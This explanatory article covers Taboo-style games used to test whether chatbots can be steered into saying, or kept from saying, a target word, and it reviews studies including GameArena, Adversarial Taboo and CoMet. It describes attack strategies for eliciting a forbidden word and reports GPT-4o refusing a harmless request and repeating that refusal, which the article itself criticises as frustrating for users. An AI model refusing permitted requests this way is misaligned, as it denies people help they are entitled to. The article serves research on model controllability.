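# Word games that test whether chatbots can be made to say, or kept from saying, a given word

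## What the games are and what they test

In some word games, one player has to say, guess or avoid a particular word, called the target word. The best known is Taboo. Researchers now run versions in which one or both players are language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies, and a few companies offer versions to the public. The games test, on a small scale, whether a model will follow a developer's instruction not to say something, and whether it will still do so when a user is trying to make it say the word. This matters to anyone who deploys a chatbot.

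*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a game between two people. The attacker receives the target word "banana", which the defender never sees. The attacker begins by asking for a fruit recommendation, and the defender suggests an apple. The attacker then steers the conversation more specifically towards bananas. If the defender says "banana" in reply, the attacker wins. But the defender may guess the hidden word once, at any time, so a defender who notices where the conversation is heading can win by guessing "banana".

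A defender could avoid saying the word by talking nonsense or changing the subject. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues have the referee (whatever decides whether a player broke a rule, and who won) also check that each utterance is grammatical and relevant to the conversation. After a fixed number of turns, ten in their experiments, a defender who has not yet guessed the word must do so, and a wrong guess at that point makes the game a tie.

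### From the party game to four computer games

These games all derive from Taboo, a party game that Brian Hersch designed and Parker Brothers published in 1989, according to the game's page on People of Play, a toy-industry site. Each card carries a target word and five restricted words, usually the ones that would make the target too easy to convey. One player, the clue-giver, describes the target to teammates, the guessers, without using any word on the card. The rule sheet from Hasbro (2023), which now sells the game, shows a sample card for "meatballs" with "spaghetti", "sauce", "gravy", "beef" and "pork" as the restricted words. "Grandma makes these with pasta!" is a legal clue because "pasta" is not on the card. A member of the other team looks over the clue-giver's shoulder and sounds a squeaker at any violation, which gives the other team the point.

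Much of the rule sheet concerns what counts as saying a word. Parts of a word count, so players can't say "space" or "ship" if the card reads "spaceship". Plurals and abbreviations count too, which rules out "feet" for "foot" and "TV" for "television". Hasbro also bans gestures, sound effects and hints such as "rhymes with", but permits singing. Every computer version needs rules on the same points, and those rules vary.

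Three questions sort the computer versions: who faces a ban on words, who knows the target word, and whether the players cooperate or compete. (Yao and colleagues sort language games in a similar way, by whether the players share a goal and whether they hold the same information.)

| Form | Who may not say what | Who knows the target word | Cooperate or compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Taboo | The clue-giver may not say the target word or the restricted words | The clue-giver | Cooperate |
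| Reversed Taboo | The person giving clues may not say the target word or, in some versions, a list of restricted words; the chatbot is free to say anything | The person | Cooperate, at least in form |
| Adversarial Taboo | The defender must not say the target word; in some versions the attacker may not say it either | The attacker | Compete |
| Symmetric duel | Each player must not say the opponent's word | Each player knows only its own | Compete |

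Ordinary Taboo between two programs keeps the party game's structure. In the version by Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, one model writes a clue, a supervising program checks it for banned words and passes it on, and a second model has three tries at the target. Speakeasy, a consumer game from the chatbot company Character.AI, is a reversed Taboo. heise online's *Like Tabu but with an AI chatbot* gives the example of a player who must get the chatbot to say "croissant" without mentioning France, Paris, pastry, butter or baking. (Its companion game, War of Words, has no target word at all; as TechRadar's *Character.AI levels up its chatbots with new games* explains, an AI referee decides who argued better over five rounds.)

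The banana game is adversarial Taboo, and its rules vary. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), an attacker who says the target word loses, and so does a defender who guesses wrong. In Yao and colleagues' version, a defender who guesses wrong only loses the chance to guess again. The harsher penalty makes a cautious defender wait longer to guess, which gives it more chances to say the word accidentally.

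In the duel, each player attacks and defends at once. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a duel called Don't Say It. Each player receives a secret word and tries to steer the other into saying it, but risks saying the opponent's word in the process. The game is a draw if neither player has said the other's word after 20 turns.

Of the three questions, who knows the word most affects what a game measures. In most research versions of adversarial Taboo, the defender does not know it. Dolenec's *AI chat game and prompt challenge* describes Forbidden Word, a consumer game in which the player picks a word that the AI must avoid and has eight attempts to trap the AI into saying it. Yao and colleagues' defender has not been told which word to avoid, so when it says "banana" it has failed to see through the attacker rather than disobeyed a rule.

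### How a language model comes to say a word

*AI Charades* (Frans, 2021) is an early reversed version of Taboo. A player receives a secret word and types sentences that hint at it. The program then adds the phrase "The word I am thinking of is" and checks the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to each possible next word. The higher the secret word ranks, the better the player's score. The model only predicts the next word, and the player's hints work by changing that prediction.

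Models make these predictions over tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, at Taboo in Italian. That model has a vocabulary of 262,145 tokens. Given some text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once the program has chosen "all", it adds the word to the text and predicts again, and "the" now has the highest probability, 0.77. A chatbot produces its whole reply this way, one token at a time.

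How the program chooses matters a good deal for a game about slips. It can always take the likeliest token, which people in the field call greedy decoding, or it can sample, that is, draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, another set of course slides, contrasts the two on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France"; unrestrained sampling can wander off into "accordion Tuesday gravel". Most systems sample with some restraint. One common control is the temperature, T, which reshapes the probabilities according to

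P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where s(w) is the model's raw score for token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature favours the front-runners. If the Stanford figures hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 "all" rises from 0.44 to about 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to about 0.02.

Because games are long, even a 2% chance of saying the forbidden word in each reply matters. If replies are independent, a model with that chance would say the word at least once in about a third of twenty-reply games. A test that takes one greedy reply per word, as Candussio and colleagues do, cannot reveal this risk, because greedy decoding never picks a token that is only the second most likely.

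A model's prompt is the text it starts from. In a chatbot, this usually includes a system prompt, which the developer writes and places before the conversation, followed by whatever the user types. The prompt normally includes the rules of a game as plain instructions. *Playpen* (2025), a study of models that learn from dialogue games, reproduces a typical example. The clue-giver's prompt gives the target word, "ordinary", and lists "common", "normal" and "plain" as related words. It also states that using any of them loses the game, while a correct guess within three tries wins it for both players. For a model, "knowing" the target word therefore means having the word in its prompt. The rules and an opponent's clues both reach the model as text, and both affect the same next-token probabilities.

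A developer who wants something more lasting can change the model itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its glossary that pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across a large body of text, and that a model with only this training is not inherently good at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training, and it is why a modern chatbot treats "do not say banana" as a request to follow rather than text to continue. Fine-tuning can also build in a particular habit, such as a way of playing Taboo or a refusal to say one word, so that the prompt doesn't need to mention it.

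### Controllability, robustness and skill

These games test two properties, controllability and robustness. Controllability is how reliably a model follows a word rule set by its developer or user when nobody is trying to make it break the rule. Robustness is how reliably it follows the rule when an opponent is trying to do so. A model could avoid the word "banana" through a thousand ordinary conversations and still say it when a player asks for the English translation of *plátano*. Ordinary Taboo tests controllability, because the clue-giver has a list of words to avoid and a partner who wants it to succeed. The cleanest test of robustness is a game like Forbidden Word, in which the defender is given the rule and the attacker tries to make the defender break it.

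These games test both kinds of obedience together with skills unrelated to obeying. A clue-giver needs word knowledge, such as that meatballs go with pasta and that a grandmother is a plausible cook. A guesser has to work back from clues to a word, which is a research problem in its own right. *A Zero-Shot Classification Approach for a Word-Guessing Challenge* (2022) presents a program built for a Taboo competition in which it only had to guess cities from hints and had no rule to follow.

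Candussio and colleagues measured rule-keeping and guessing separately and found that a model could do well at one and badly at the other. They gave models 194 Italian Taboo cards and asked for descriptions that avoided the restricted words and anything from the same root. One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, followed the rules on 97.4% of the cards when it could reason before answering. But when it was given 40 descriptions that people had written carefully, it ranked the target word among its ten most likely continuations for only 2.5% of them, whereas human readers guessed the right word from such descriptions 85% of the time. The 2.5% figure probably understates the model's ability to guess, because the researchers read its probabilities immediately after the description, and it works best when it can reason first.

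In adversarial Taboo with a hidden word, a chatbot's skill is much harder to separate from its obedience. A defender that guesses well will spot "banana" early and win, so it will look resistant to manipulation if only wins are counted. One that guesses badly may lose without having disobeyed anybody. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the game to measure reasoning instead, in particular how well a chatbot infers a likely explanation from incomplete clues. Human players try to make the chatbot say a word that it has to identify and avoid. If it says the word, *GameArena* treats this as a failure of inference, whereas a safety researcher might record it as a breach.

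In *TextArena*, a large collection of text games for models, Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) label games by skill, and their labels suggest the same conclusion. They tag Don't Say It with theory of mind (inferring what another player believes or intends), memory, bluffing and adaptability, and Taboo with strategic planning, theory of mind, logical reasoning and adaptability. Their skill categories don't include obeying an instruction, although they warn that their rankings reflect both how well a model plays and how well it understands the rules and the required format.

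### An easy check that can mislead

Despite this muddle, the games appeal to researchers because a computer can tell at once whether a word is in a text. Judging whether a chatbot was polite or truthful takes people or another model, and they disagree. Searching a reply for "banana" takes almost no computation, so researchers can run thousands of games and use each result directly as a training signal. Wang and colleagues award 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no human labelling. They argue that the abilities used in their duel are relevant to persuasion, detecting deception and defending against social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away what they should protect.

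The check is only as good as its rule for what counts as saying the word, though. A search for "banana" also catches "bananas", which Yao and colleagues count as the same word, but a search for "foot" misses "feet". Someone has to set this rule whether the checker is a text search, a trained classifier, another model or a person, and a reported violation rate means little without it.

The rule researchers check may also differ from the rule they gave the model. Candussio and colleagues deliberately did not tell models in their prompt to avoid the target word, because they wanted to see how often models would give the answer away. Their scoring counts a description of meatballs that contains the word "meatballs" as an error, since it ruins the game. But the error is weak evidence about obedience, because the model broke no instruction it had received.

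A missing word also doesn't prove that a model was holding it back. The conversation may never have come near the word, or the replies may have been so vague that no particular word was likely. This justifies Yao and colleagues' relevance check, and the use of a guesser in ordinary Taboo, where a clue that breaks no rule but conveys nothing still loses. Chalamalasetti and colleagues therefore keep two scores. One is the share of games that the supervising program had to abort because a player did not produce a valid move. The other rewards speed by dividing 100 points by the number of guesses needed, so success on the second try earns 50 points and three failures earn zero. But the speed score measures both players together, so a zero could result from a poor clue or poor guesses.

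## People playing against chatbots

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many of them made by other users. In December 2024 the company was running a closed test of two word games, Speakeasy and "Say the Same Word", according to TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased software features. The test version kept scores and played an animation when somebody won. In January 2025 the company opened Speakeasy and another game, War of Words, to a wider group of users. "Say the Same Word" seems not to have been released to the public under that name.

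### Speakeasy and War of Words

To play Speakeasy, a user picks a character, taps a controller icon and starts a new chat, which leaves earlier conversations untouched. Each round has a new target word and a new set of restricted words. Growthyweb's *New Character.AI Games* (2025), a personal blog post that draws on the company's announcement, gives the example of getting a character to say "elephant" without using "big", "grey", "trunk", "tusks" or "ear flaps". A player could type "the largest animal on land", which uses none of these, and almost any chatbot would reply "elephant". The difficulty therefore depends on the list and on how strictly the referee reads it. Neither the blog nor the press reports explain whether "bigger" is allowed when "big" is restricted, or whether "ears" counts as "ear flaps".

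Growthyweb and TechRadar also describe the character's role in Speakeasy differently. Growthyweb says the player gets the character to guess a secret word, which suggests that the character knows it is in a game and is trying to help. TechRadar says the player tricks the chatbot into saying the word, which suggests that it may not know it is in a game. Since only the player has to avoid any words, a win reflects the player's clues and the model's word knowledge, and shows little about the model's controllability or robustness.

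TechRadar says the AI referee in War of Words rewards the better arguments, but the themes Growthyweb lists go beyond debate to a tennis match, a cooking contest and a "sass-off". A tennis match played by text has no obvious "better argument", so the referee presumably also rewards wit or invention. A text search could not decide such a contest, so the outcome depends entirely on a language model's judgement. Growthyweb also mentions a third game, Match Me if You Can, in which the player guesses a character's favourite food and habits and a judge scores the answers, though TechRadar counts only two games at launch.

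Both games were for paying subscribers only, according to heise online, but TechRadar and Growthyweb say that some free users had access too.

Dominic Perella, then the interim chief executive, said in December 2024 that the company wanted to build "a truly immersive entertainment platform", according to Growthyweb. TechRadar sees the games as part of that effort and suggests that they might also shift the conversation after accusations that the company's chatbots had harmed teenagers' mental health. heise online gives the commercial reason that games can keep people on the platform for longer.

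It is unclear whether anyone can still play them. In February 2026 Character.AI launched c.ai Labs, a separate area for experimental features. SQ Magazine lists Streams, Stories, Comics, Podcasts, Image Studio and Classic Books there, but no word game, although the games could have stayed on the main platform. On 12 October the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy. On 2 December it reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had bid more than $32 million for the consumer platform, which is to keep running.

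The win rates for both games and the instructions the referee follows are not publicly known. Speakeasy shows that a company thought people would enjoy steering a chatbot towards a word, but evidence of how often they succeed has to come from research.

### Taboo in GameArena

The fullest record of people playing such a game comes from *GameArena*, a reasoning test that Hu and colleagues built at UC San Diego and UC Berkeley. (In some public games, players try to extract a password or a banned phrase from a chatbot, but those games are designed to find security failures.) Over ten weeks from July to September 2024, the researchers collected 2,240 game sessions from players they recruited through Cloud Research, an online service for finding study participants, and paid $8 an hour. The software assigned each session one of three games and one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude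 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. All five models are now long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest, but the scoring problem that the study uncovered also applies to newer models.

Hu and colleagues wanted to test reasoning with games because the usual tests have known faults. Fixed sets of questions leak into training data, and models soon master them. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, can reward an attractive style over good reasoning. A game's result doesn't depend on taste, and people may play it for fun. In a survey of 100 participants who tried both, more than 70% liked the games and 45% liked voting on Chatbot Arena.

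*GameArena* also reports that 86.9% of its sessions produced usable data, compared with 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations in the same week. That comparison is less fair than the survey, because *GameArena*'s players were paid workers and Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers.

Two of the three games involve no forbidden word. In Akinator, the player thinks of an object and the model tries to identify it by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. In Bluffing, the player makes a personal statement, such as "I have been to space", and the model asks up to five questions, then decides whether the statement is true.

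In Taboo, the player is the attacker and the model is the defender. The software gives the player a target word from a fixed list, and the player has five questions, each of at most 140 characters, to make the model say the word without using it themselves. In the researchers' example, the target is "eggs". The player asks about common breakfast foods, and the model suggests cereal. The player then asks about foods that people scramble or fry, and the model says "eggs". A keyword search of both the player's and the model's messages determines the result. Hu and colleagues do not explain how the search treats plurals or related words.

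The model's prompt never contains the target word. It instructs the model to guess the word the player has in mind and states that the model will lose if the player gets it to say that word. The model should answer each question naturally, ask none of its own, and guess only if it is very confident or has already said the word. After the fifth question it may make a last guess, but the prompt includes a warning that a wrong one could lose the game. A model that hasn't worked out the word can lower its risk of saying it by saying very little, but this conflicts with the instruction to converse naturally.

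The player wins only if the model says the target word within five rounds and then fails to guess it, although the model is told in its prompt that saying the word settles the game. In one transcript, the target was "Samoa" and the defender was Llama. The player asked about islands around Australia, then about an island near New Zealand beginning with S, and then which ethnicity has the world's highest obesity rate. Llama's reply to the last question mentioned both "Samoan" and "Samoa". Llama was then told that this reply contained the target word and was asked to guess it. The guess was easy because Llama only had to pick the likeliest word from what it had just written. It guessed "Samoa", and the software recorded a win for the model.

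### What the win rates measure

The models won between 61% and 67% of their Taboo games. The table gives the win rates for all three games. The researchers optimised five system prompts for each game and picked one at random for every session. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across those five prompts.

| Model | Taboo | Akinator | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.58 ± 0.13 |
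| Mistral Large 2 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |

The differences in the Taboo column are too small to rank the models. If the 2,240 sessions were spread evenly over games and models, each model played about 150 games of Taboo, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.06 between two models. The wording of the system prompt may have mattered more than the choice of model. With about 30 games per prompt, chance alone would give a standard deviation across prompts of around 0.09, but the standard deviation for Claude and Llama was 0.18.

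A model can also win after saying the word, as Llama did with "Samoa", so a win rate of 0.67 doesn't mean that the model avoided the word in 67% of games. If the researchers applied the rule as they state it, a player can win only when the model has said the word, so the models must have said it in at least the 33% to 39% of games that they lost. The true rate also includes games in which a model said the word and then guessed it, but Hu and colleagues do not report how many there were.

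Mistral won almost no games of Akinator and none of Bluffing, yet came second at Taboo. Hu and colleagues found that in all three games it often failed to follow the rules or make a prediction. A model that never makes a prediction loses at Akinator and Bluffing, but it wins at Taboo when the player runs out of questions.

A transcript of one of Mistral's wins shows this happening. The player's first clue was that the thing "originates from the field", and Mistral asked for more context. The player added that the main ingredient grows in a field. Mistral asked whether the ingredient was common in cooking or baking, and the player said yes. Mistral then said the game could start and invited the player to ask a question. The player replied, "I thought I asked the questions", and Mistral again invited a first question. In a fifth message, the player asked what questions these were supposed to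 be. Mistral explained that they were to help it guess the secret word, and the software recorded a win for the model. Mistral had never come near the target and had broken its instructions by asking questions of its own, but the keyword search had no way to penalise either failing.

In another game, GPT-4o avoided a word more knowingly. The player asked for the home of the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* and a Rick James song about a "very kinky girl", and GPT-4o correctly answered "Rivendell" and "Super Freak". The player then asked it to join the second half of the song title to the second half of the elves' home. GPT-4o replied that it could see what the player was trying to do and would not combine the words. It refused again when the player offered a rhyme and when the player asked how it could ever guess an invented word without using one. GPT-4o had then gone five questions without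 saying the target, which is enough to avoid defeat under the rules.

Whether GPT-4o played well depends on what the game is meant to test. The exchange is close to worthless as a test of reasoning, because GPT-4o never had to name the word. It seems more useful as a test of obedience, because the model noticed an attempt to lead it into saying a forbidden word and refused. But it did so by rejecting a harmless request to join two words, and it kept refusing as the questions changed. A customer-service chatbot that protected a banned word this way would frustrate people who weren't trying to make it say the word.

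Hu and colleagues say Taboo wins are a poor guide to reasoning because models could win by refusing to engage, but they do not count how many wins came about this way. A rough limit can be worked out from the length of the games. GPT-4o's games lasted 3.19 rounds on average. Even if every game that ended early had ended in the first round, at most about 55% could have gone to the full five, and GPT-4o won 67%. If the early games took two rounds on average, which is more plausible, about 40% went to the full five. So a good share of GPT-4o's wins must have come earlier, through a correct guess or a player breaking the rules. Mistral's games averaged 3.43 rounds, so at most about 61% could have gone to full length, and it won 66%. Refusal therefore cannot account for all of either model's wins.

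### Reconstructing what the models could guess

To learn more than the outcome of each game, Hu and colleagues analyzed the games after they ended. They gave each model the same system prompt, settings and conversation up to each round of the original game, and asked it for a ranked list of likely target words. A list normally had 5 to 16 words, though a very confident model could give just one. The researchers then calculated how often the target appeared in these lists, in which round it first appeared and how high it ranked at the end.

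| Model | Lists containing the target | Average round of first appearance | Average final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71% | 1.98 | 4.04 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 66% | 2.05 | 4.89 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 2.47 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 2.55 | 2.44 |

Claude did well at finding the target, which typically entered its list by the second round and ended at or near the top, although Claude had one of the two lowest win rates. GPT-4o had the highest win rate but was slower to find the word and less sure of it. Two thirds of Mistral's lists contained the target, so it often did better than in the game about the field. But the target ranked only about fifth on its final lists, which would be little use to a model that had to choose one word.

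Hu and colleagues then asked whether either way of scoring Taboo agreed with established tests of reasoning. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs).

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that as many pairs of models are in the same order as in opposite orders. One of the comparison tests was GPQA, a fixed set of graduate-level questions. Ranking the five models by Taboo wins gave a tau of −0.2 with GPQA. Ranking them by the reconstructed guesses gave a tau of 0.8, which means that nine of the ten pairs were in the same order. The figures for a second test, LiveBench-Reasoning, don't independently confirm these results, because they are the same only as a consequence of both tests ranking the five models in the same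 order.

The contrast between −0.2 and 0.8 is the study's most striking result, but it is less solid than it looks, partly because the −0.2 depends on how a tie is broken. Claude and Gemini both won 61% of their Taboo games, and the researchers put Claude ahead in their published ranking. Tau is 0 with that ranking and −0.2 only if Gemini is placed ahead instead. This matters little for the conclusion, since neither value suggests any link between winning at Taboo and doing well on GPQA.

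The 0.8 for Taboo is more doubtful. Hu and colleagues say they measure this kind of reasoning by the round in which the target first appears in a model's list of guesses and by its final position there. They rank the models on the reconstructed guesses as Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, but neither measure gives that order. By first appearance, Claude leads Llama and Mistral, and tau with GPQA is 0.4. By final position, Gemini moves up to second and tau is 0.6. Ranking the models by how many lists contained the target gives only 0.2. The published order matches the one for Akinator, where the first-appearance figures do produce it. The researchers do not explain how they combined the measures for Taboo. In every version of the ranking, the guesses agree with GPQA better than the wins do, but the gap may be much smaller than the headline figures imply.

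Five models is also a very small sample. They can be ranked in 120 different orders, and five of those would give a tau of at least 0.8 with GPQA, so chance alone would produce such a match about 4% of the time. Hu and colleagues put the probability at 0.6%, using a formula that treats the ten pairs of models as independent. The pairs aren't independent, because if Claude beats GPT-4o and GPT-4o beats Llama, Claude must also rank above Llama.

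The rules and Mistral's results are therefore stronger reasons to distrust the win rate than the correlations are. A defender can win without guessing, and the transcripts show this happening. Mistral did well at the game that didn't require an answer, though it could hardly win one that did.

The reconstructed guesses also have a weakness as a record of what a model was "thinking", because asking for a list of likely words gives the model a new task. It may list the right word without having worked it out while answering questions during the game. The lists measure whether the clues were enough for that model to work out the word. This is still useful because it distinguishes a defender that could have known which word to avoid from one that could not.

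That separation would help anyone using the same games to study obedience. If a model says the target when the word was already near the top of its list, it could have recognised the risk but said the word anyway. If the word was not on the list, the model said it without having identified it as a possible target. In the "Samoa" game, Llama's list after the second question contained only places such as Stewart Island and South Island, so it had not yet guessed the target. Its list for the third round began with "Samoan", but it is unclear whether Llama could have produced that before replying. Hu and colleagues say in one place that they ask for the list after the player's question, but in another they include the model's own reply, which in this case already contained the answer. They do not report how often the models said a word that they had already listed.

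Requiring a final guess, as Yao and colleagues do, would deal with refusal more directly. Under that rule, Mistral's game about the field would almost certainly have been a tie, and GPT-4o would have had to say what it thought the two halves made.

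## Programs playing against programs

When programs play both sides, researchers can run thousands of games and change one player's strategy while keeping the other's fixed. Yao and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this with the banana game, which they call Adversarial Taboo, in a study first posted in 2019 and published in 2021. Their players were weak by today's standards, and one of the chatbots was built on GPT-2. The win rates are therefore out of date, but the reasons they changed are still worth knowing.

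### The rules of Adversarial Taboo

The rules are the same as in the banana game. Only the attacker knows the target word, and the defender gets a single guess. The attacker speaks first, and each player makes one utterance per turn. If after ten turns the attacker hasn't gotten the defender to say the word and the defender hasn't guessed it, the game is a tie.

In ordinary Taboo, a clue-giver can use a fill-in-the-blank question. Yao and colleagues give the example of "Long short-term what?" for the target word "memory". (Long short-term memory is a type of neural network.) In Adversarial Taboo, the same question would give the word away to the defender, who could guess it and win, so the attacker has to make the defender likely to say the word without making it obvious.

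### Four rounds of attack and defence

The first experiment reduced the conversation to questions and answers. The attacker was a program that turned sentences from Wikipedia into questions. The defender looked up the three most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and picked out a few words as its answer. Yao and colleagues played five games with each of 563 target words, or about 2,800 games for each pair of strategies. They repeated the experiment with two answer-finding models, DocQA and one based on BERT, an early Google language model. These are the DocQA results:

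| Attacker | Defender | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Ties | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Just answers | 99.5% | – | 0.5% | 1.94 |
| Direct questions | Guesses when confident | 39.7% | 59.9% | 0.4% | 1.91 |
| Indirect questions | Guesses when confident | 70.8% | 26.1% | 3.1% | 3.64 |
| Indirect questions | Holds back its best answer | 55.7% | 28.5% | 15.8% | 4.87 |

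At first, the attacker asked questions whose answer was the target word, and the defender answered them. The defender made no guesses, so it could not win. The 99.5% shows little beyond the two programs' ability to communicate.

Yao and colleagues then let the defender guess. It calculated its confidence in each answer a as

conf(a) = exp(s_start(a) + s_end(a)),

where the two terms are the model's raw scores for the beginning and end of the answer. If the confidence passed a threshold, the defender used the answer as its guess instead of saying it in conversation. This cut the attacker's win rate to 39.7%, although the defender had no insight into the attacker's plan. Because the questions were direct, the answer to the question was the target word, and the defender only had to be sure of its answer. The attacker could still win when the defender wasn't confident enough to guess and said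 the word, or had already wasted its guess.

The attacker next tried also asking about topics related to the target. A defender that guessed whenever its confidence was high would then often use its only guess on a related word instead of the target. The attacker's win rate rose to 70.8%, but the indirect approach nearly doubled the average length of a game.

In the last round, the defender stopped saying its best answer and gave its second choice if that was relevant enough. It also added up its confidence over several turns before guessing. The attacker's win rate fell by 15.1 percentage points, but 12.7 of those points went to ties and only 2.4 to defender wins. The defender had become much better at avoiding the word but hardly any better at guessing it. The BERT-based defender showed the same pattern less strongly, with 7.6 points going to ties and 4.3 to defender wins.

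This defence also has a drawback that the win rates don't measure. The defender isn't told which word is dangerous, so it withholds its best answer even to harmless questions, which it could answer normally if it were told the word.

Yao and colleagues hoped that competition would lead programs to discover such strategies themselves, but they wrote all of these strategies by hand. Later studies trained models on the game, including *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* and, more recently, *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

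### Why most chatbot games ended in ties

The second experiment used free conversation. The two defenders were DialoGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-2, and ConceptFlow, which uses a map of related concepts to plan its replies. The attacker chose its messages from a collection of Reddit conversations, using one of four types of strategy. The simplest steered only the opening of the conversation, and another steered every turn. A third used a classifier, trained on Reddit users' replies, to predict which posts would prompt a reply containing the target word. The fourth trained that classifier on the defender's own replies.

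The table gives the attacker's win rate over 567 target words, again with five games per word.

| Attack | ConceptFlow, no defence | ConceptFlow, with guessing | DialoGPT, no defence | DialoGPT, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the opening | 6.2% | – | 4.5% | – |
| Steers every turn | 37.0% | 32.9% | 29.3% | 28.8% |
| Predicts replies from Reddit users' behaviour | 29.5% | 23.3% | 29.6% | 27.9% |
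| Predicts replies from the defender's behaviour | 50.9% | 38.2% | 16.3% | 15.0% |

In 12 of the 14 pairings, most games were ties, but this does not necessarily show strong defence. When the attacker steered only the opening, DialoGPT got through 95.5% of its games without saying the target, even though it had no rule to follow and was not trying to guess anything. The conversation just moved on to other topics. A report that a chatbot avoided a word in 95% of conversations therefore means little unless it also gives the rate for the same chatbot without the rule.

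Training the classifier on the defender's own replies produced the best attack on ConceptFlow but worked much less well on DialoGPT. Yao and colleagues attributed the difference to DialoGPT's broad training data, which made its replies more varied and harder to predict.

Guessing helped ConceptFlow more than it helped DialoGPT. ConceptFlow guessed the target in 5.6% to 14.6% of games, depending on the attack, and DialoGPT in at most 1.7%. DialoGPT's guess was the noun it was most likely to say, which could have little to do with the attacker's target. In one game, the target was "comedy", and the attacker began with a post about a film based on a comic book. DialoGPT guessed "overrun", then replied with a remark about the film's cost overrun. Two turns later it mentioned "comedy movies" and lost.

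### Concrete words and human defenders

The attacker succeeded more often in getting chatbots to say concrete words and had trouble with highly abstract ones. Yao and colleagues compared its success on each word with published ratings of concreteness, which measure the extent to which people can perceive the thing a word stands for. "Bicycle", for example, is more concrete than "intelligence".

Yao and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One possible reason is that a concrete thing often has one obvious name, whereas a speaker can discuss intelligence using words such as "clever" or "bright". Concrete words may also be more common in casual conversation, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations. The pattern affects how to read the question-and-answer experiment, because its target words were all rated above 4.5 out of 5 for concreteness. The attacker's high win rates there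 came entirely from the kind of word that chatbots were most easily led to say.

Yao and colleagues also had native English speakers defend against the program that steered every turn, in 50 games where the speakers did not know they were playing and 50 where they knew the rules.

| Human defenders | Attacker wins | Defender wins | Ties | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know about the game | 60% | – | 40% | 7.04 |
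| Knew the rules | 46% | 10% | 44% | 7.24 |

Knowing about the game seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The attacker won 30 games in one group and 23 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

More surprisingly, people who were simply chatting said the word more often than the undefended chatbots, which the same attack had beaten in only 37.0% and 29.3% of games. One game with a human defender suggests why. The target was "bull", and the attacker mentioned Milwaukee's basketball team and a player called Jimmy. The defender recognised Jimmy Butler, named his team, the Bulls, and lost. A chatbot that knew less about basketball, or followed the conversation less closely, might never have reached the word. Better understanding can make a speaker more likely to say the target, as well as more likely to spot it.

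The target word was hard to spot even for people who were looking for it. In one game with the target "mile", the program talked about engines and worn-out car parts, and a defender who knew the rules guessed "vehicle". The game ended in a tie.

### The same game with newer models

In *CoMet*, Xu and Zhong (2025) tested whether newer models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, play Adversarial Taboo better when they can understand and use metaphors. Their system, also called CoMet, uses a series of prompts to have a model look for metaphors in what the other player says, estimate what that player believes, plan a strategy and then write its reply. For comparison, they had models play with an ordinary prompt to reason step by step.

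Every model that Xu and Zhong tested as a CoMet defender won more than 85% of its games against a GPT-4o attacker that reasoned step by step. The best, GPT-4o, won 87%. The choice of model made almost no difference once all the models had the same series of prompts. The prompts mattered more, and they report that CoMet raised win rates by 47% for attackers and 30% for defenders over the baseline. A win rate in this game therefore measures a model together with its prompts, and it may not hold if the prompts change.

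Xu and Zhong also changed the rules so that a defender who fails to guess the word loses. This removes ties, and a defender can no longer avoid losing by refusing to engage. But an attacker can now win without getting the defender to say the word, so the attacker's win rate no longer measures how often the defender says it.

### TextArena and its word games

Most current work of this kind uses shared software. The best-known collection is TextArena, where models play text games against each other and against people. It had 57 games when it launched in 2025 and now has more than 100. Guertler and colleagues, who created it, turned to games for the same reason as Hu and colleagues, which was that models were mastering fixed tests. A ranking based on competition has no maximum score, so it can separate models as long as one is better than another.

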